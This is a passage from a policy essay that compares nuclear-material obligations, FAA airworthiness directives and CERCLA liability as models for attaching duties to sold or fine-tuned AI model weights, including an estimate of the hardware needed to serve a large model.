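Uranium accounting also relies on quantities that inspectors can reconcile. If a company mixes its 4 obligated tonnes into a larger stock, they become a smaller share of the stock, but the amount is still 4 tonnes. Merging M does not use it up, and anyone can make a thousand copies of the result, so there is no fixed total to check.

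Another nuclear practice suits merged models better. If an American plant enriches Australian uranium, the product carries American obligations as well as Australian ones, and later holders must meet both. A merged model could likewise carry the duties attached to all of its parents. But people often merge models that are themselves the product of merges, so duties could accumulate from dozens of ancestors, some of which contributed almost nothing.

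The duties would therefore need a way to end. Under the Australian treaty, obligations can end when nuclear material is no longer usable or has become "practicably irrecoverable". Both sides accept the International Atomic Energy Agency's judgment on this. An AI regulator could end the duties on a merged model if tests showed that M's dangerous ability was gone and that fine-tuning could not easily restore it. Until then, the duties could outlast the arrangement that created them, as they do under the treaty. Its initial term is 30 years, but its main obligations continue for as long as the material is usable and remains in the other side's territory or control.

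### Aircraft and the maker's continuing duties

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. If it later finds an unsafe condition likely to affect other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. Under *Airworthiness Directives* (eCFR, 2002), a directive can require inspections, repairs or limits on the aircraft's use. It can also apply to an engine, a propeller or an appliance. Anyone who operates the product without complying commits a new violation each time they operate it.

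The person flying an aircraft usually played no part in causing its defects. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains how the work is divided. The holder of the type certificate, usually the manufacturer, must report defects, design a correction and include it in future production. Owners and operators must make sure their own aircraft comply with every directive that applies.

An aircraft operator that hires someone to do required work remains responsible for it. Shackelford's *Administrator Assesses Civil Penalty Against Flight School for Operating Aircraft Past Deadlines*, a law firm's summary, describes a case against Ace Pilot Training. The school had flown three aircraft without completing required work, and it blamed the repair station that maintained them. The FAA sought $30,000, and its administrator imposed a penalty on the school.

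This division of work would suit small companies that hold M. The manufacturer and the FAA discover that a part tends to crack, so a flight school doesn't have to, and the directive specifies what the school must inspect and when. In the same way, a regulator could order everyone who runs M to install a specific filter or disconnect the model from certain tools until Company A releases a corrected version. A 40-person firm could obey such an order without hiring a team of safety researchers. But the regulator would need a different unit for penalties, since a busy host may run M millions of times a day.

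Airworthiness directives also handle modified products well. A directive still applies if someone has altered the aircraft, even in the area the directive addresses. If the alteration makes the required work impossible, the operator must ask the FAA to approve another method. The request must explain how the operator will deal with the unsafe condition, unless the operator can show that the alteration eliminated it.

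Under this rule, someone who fine-tuned M would remain bound by an order about it unless they could show that their change had removed the danger. The law would not need a compute threshold to decide when M had become a new model. Holders could also propose alternatives. A hospital that used M only on an isolated network might persuade the regulator that it didn't need a filter designed for public chatbots.

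But the aircraft rules depend on reliable identification. Aircraft have serial numbers and registration marks, and the FAA keeps a register of owners. Anyone who sells an American-registered aircraft must give the buyer its maintenance records, including the status of each directive. The FAA may also reinspect an aircraft or engine at any time, according to a Government Publishing Office document. Renaming a copy of M leaves no comparable record, so an inspector may first have to prove that the copy is M.

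A directive must also give the operator something effective to do. A mechanic can replace a cracked part, but there may be no known way to remove a dangerous ability from M without damaging the rest of the model. The only effective order might then be to stop running M, which the people most likely to misuse it would be least likely to obey.

### Contaminated land

Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, known as CERCLA or Superfund, in 1980, after the discovery of buried chemical waste beneath a neighborhood at Love Canal, New York. The act tracks a contaminated site and makes four groups of people responsible for cleaning it up:

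- the current owner or operator
- anyone who owned or operated the site when someone disposed of hazardous substances there
- anyone who arranged for the disposal of those substances
- transporters who chose the site

The government does not have to prove that any of them was careless. It can usually recover the whole cost from one of them, unless that party shows a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. A party that pays can sue the others for their shares.

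In *New York v. Shore Realty* (1985), a developer had bought a waterfront site on Long Island where others had stored about 700,000 gallons of hazardous chemicals. A federal appeals court held the developer liable as the current owner, whether or not it had caused the contamination. Selling the land does not release the earlier polluter either. The buyer and seller can agree on who will bear the cost, but this does not end either one's liability to the government.

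Past owners who had no part in the pollution are more likely to avoid liability. Someone who bought the land after the dumping ended and sold it before the cleanup is often not liable. But an owner who learned of a leak and sold the land without telling the buyer can still be liable.

CERCLA originally strongly discouraged buyers from taking on old industrial land, even land they could have cleaned up and reused. In 2002 Congress added a defense for "bona fide prospective purchasers", which protects buyers even if they know about the contamination. The buyer must investigate the site before the purchase, have no disqualifying connection to a liable party, and show that all disposal took place before the purchase. Afterward, the buyer must cooperate with the cleanup and take reasonable steps to stop continuing leaks and limit people's exposure.

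A buyer who investigates carefully can still lose the defense by neglecting the site afterward. In *PCS Nitrogen v. Ashley II of Charleston* (2013), a company that bought part of a former fertilizer plant lost it because the company did not clean out and fill old sumps that might have been leaking. The government can also place a lien on a protected buyer's land to recover some of its cleanup costs, up to the increase in value that the cleanup produced.

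A similar defense could encourage careful sales of M. The law could make each new holder share liability for harm from defects already in the model, but excuse a buyer who examined M's ancestry and test results before the purchase, then guarded the weights and corrected known problems. The 40-person firm would then have a strong reason to refuse M unless Company A supplied its safety records.

CERCLA would be a poor fit for M once its weights are published. A plot of land has few current owners, who share one body of contamination, whereas published weights could have millions of holders. Joint liability could make a student pay for harm that a stranger caused with another copy. A legislature could limit each holder's liability to harm from their own copy, but it would then lose CERCLA's main advantage, that the government can collect from whoever has the money.

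### Testing model weights against the same conditions

These regimes work because officials can count or locate the property, find its holder, and expect the holder to comply. Holders also have something to lose if they don't. Model weights meet these conditions only sometimes.

| Condition | Nuclear material | Aircraft | Contaminated land | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable item | Tonnes of uranium and plutonium | Serial-numbered aircraft and engines | Fixed parcels | Any number of identical copies |
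| Register or inspection | National accounts and international inspections | Owner register, maintenance records and inspections | Land records and soil tests | Possible for known holders and large data centers |
| Holder able to perform | Governments and licensed companies | Operators, with hired mechanics | Owners and past polluters, with hired cleanup firms | Anyone from a large developer to a hobbyist |
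| Cost to losing the asset | Loss of fuel | A grounded aircraft | Loss of the land's value | High for a scarce model, almost none for a published one |

#### Counting copies

In March 2024, a driver transporting Australian uranium abroad found a broken seal and an open container door. ASNO investigated with the regulatory authority and received assurance that all the material was accounted for. That check was useful because any stolen uranium would have been missing. An inventory of M would not reveal a theft if the thief copied it and left the original untouched.

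A register could still record authorized transfers. ASNO compares its partners' reports with shipping documents and calculations of how much material their plants should have lost or produced. Company A and the 40-person firm could both report the sale of M, so a missing report from either would be noticeable. But if a holder secretly copies M onto a spare drive, there is no trading partner whose report could reveal the copy.

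#### Finding the hardware

Officials may have more success counting the machines that run M. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 25 could hold M's two terabytes, and fewer could hold a compressed version. A small company could keep that many in an ordinary server room.

A large public service needs far more hardware. With M's trillion weights, producing one token takes about 2 trillion operations. If the service handles 100 billion tokens a day, it needs 2×10^23 operations a day. A chip that sustains 3×10^14 operations per second can perform about 2.6×10^19 in a day, so the service would need at least:

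2×10^23 ÷ 2.6×10^19 ≈ 7,700 chips

With their servers and cooling, these chips would draw roughly 10 megawatts of electricity. That number would change with the hardware and the model's design, since many models use only some of their weights for each token. A service on that scale would still be hard to hide, because chip sales, power contracts and cloud bills would leave records.

Hardware records could therefore help a regulator find companies that serve M to millions of people and check whether they obeyed an order about M. The records would be much less useful against a criminal group that needed M to answer only a few thousand questions. Inspectors who found a data center would also have to determine which model was running there, because the same chips can run many models.

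#### Who can do the work and what they stand to lose

Nuclear companies need licenses, and aircraft are expensive to buy and maintain, so most holders in those industries have some money and expertise. Anyone with a large enough drive can hold M. A legislature could restrict possession of M to licensed companies while it has only a few holders, or give small holders simple instructions like those in an airworthiness directive. Neither approach would enable a hobbyist to test M for new dangers.

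The threat of losing an asset is also weaker when the asset is a model's weights. Under the treaty with Euratom, if one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it after consultations, the supplier can require the return of its nuclear material. A power company that returns its uranium no longer has the fuel, but a firm could return M to Company A on a drive and keep using a hidden copy.

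While M is scarce, its holders still have a commercial reason to protect it. A firm that has paid hundreds of millions of dollars for exclusive access loses much of what it bought if the weights leak, and a cloud host could lose customers over a theft. Publishing the weights removes that incentive. A person who can download M again in an hour loses almost nothing when a regulator orders them to delete it.

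### What the seller still owes

None of these regimes automatically releases everyone who was responsible before a sale. An aircraft manufacturer must keep reporting defects and designing fixes after delivering an aircraft, and a polluter remains liable for land it no longer owns. Holders who neither made the product nor caused the pollution can often end their duties by selling. A flight school that sells an aircraft no longer has to carry out directives on it, and a past landowner who had no part in the dumping often owes nothing. The nuclear treaty lets European authorities end their obligations for exported material only if Australia has consented to the transfer or approved the destination in advance, so they remain bound if a company ships the material without permission.

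Keeping the manufacturer or polluter involved has practical benefits. The aircraft manufacturer understands the design, and the polluter may be the only one who knows what it buried. Continuing liability also makes it harder for a company to escape its obligations by selling a dangerous asset to a shell company with no money.

If Company A sold M to the 40-person firm under similar rules, the firm would secure its copy, install required fixes and report incidents. A would continue to investigate defects in the original, prepare corrections and warn the firm about dangers it found. A couldn't guard the firm's servers and would not have to. If the firm made M more dangerous by fine-tuning it, the firm would be responsible for that change, though A might still have to help the regulator understand the original model.

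The arrangement would fail if A went out of business. Pilots of "orphaned" aircraft, whose type certificates no longer have an active holder, already face this problem. The FAA can still issue a directive, but there may be no manufacturer to design the repair. For contaminated land, Congress created a fund, financed largely by taxes on the oil and chemical industries, to cover cleanups when no liable party could pay. A legislature could charge AI developers a similar levy and require them to deposit their models' training and test records with a regulator. If A dissolved, the regulator could pay another laboratory to investigate M's defects and prepare fixes for the firms still running M.
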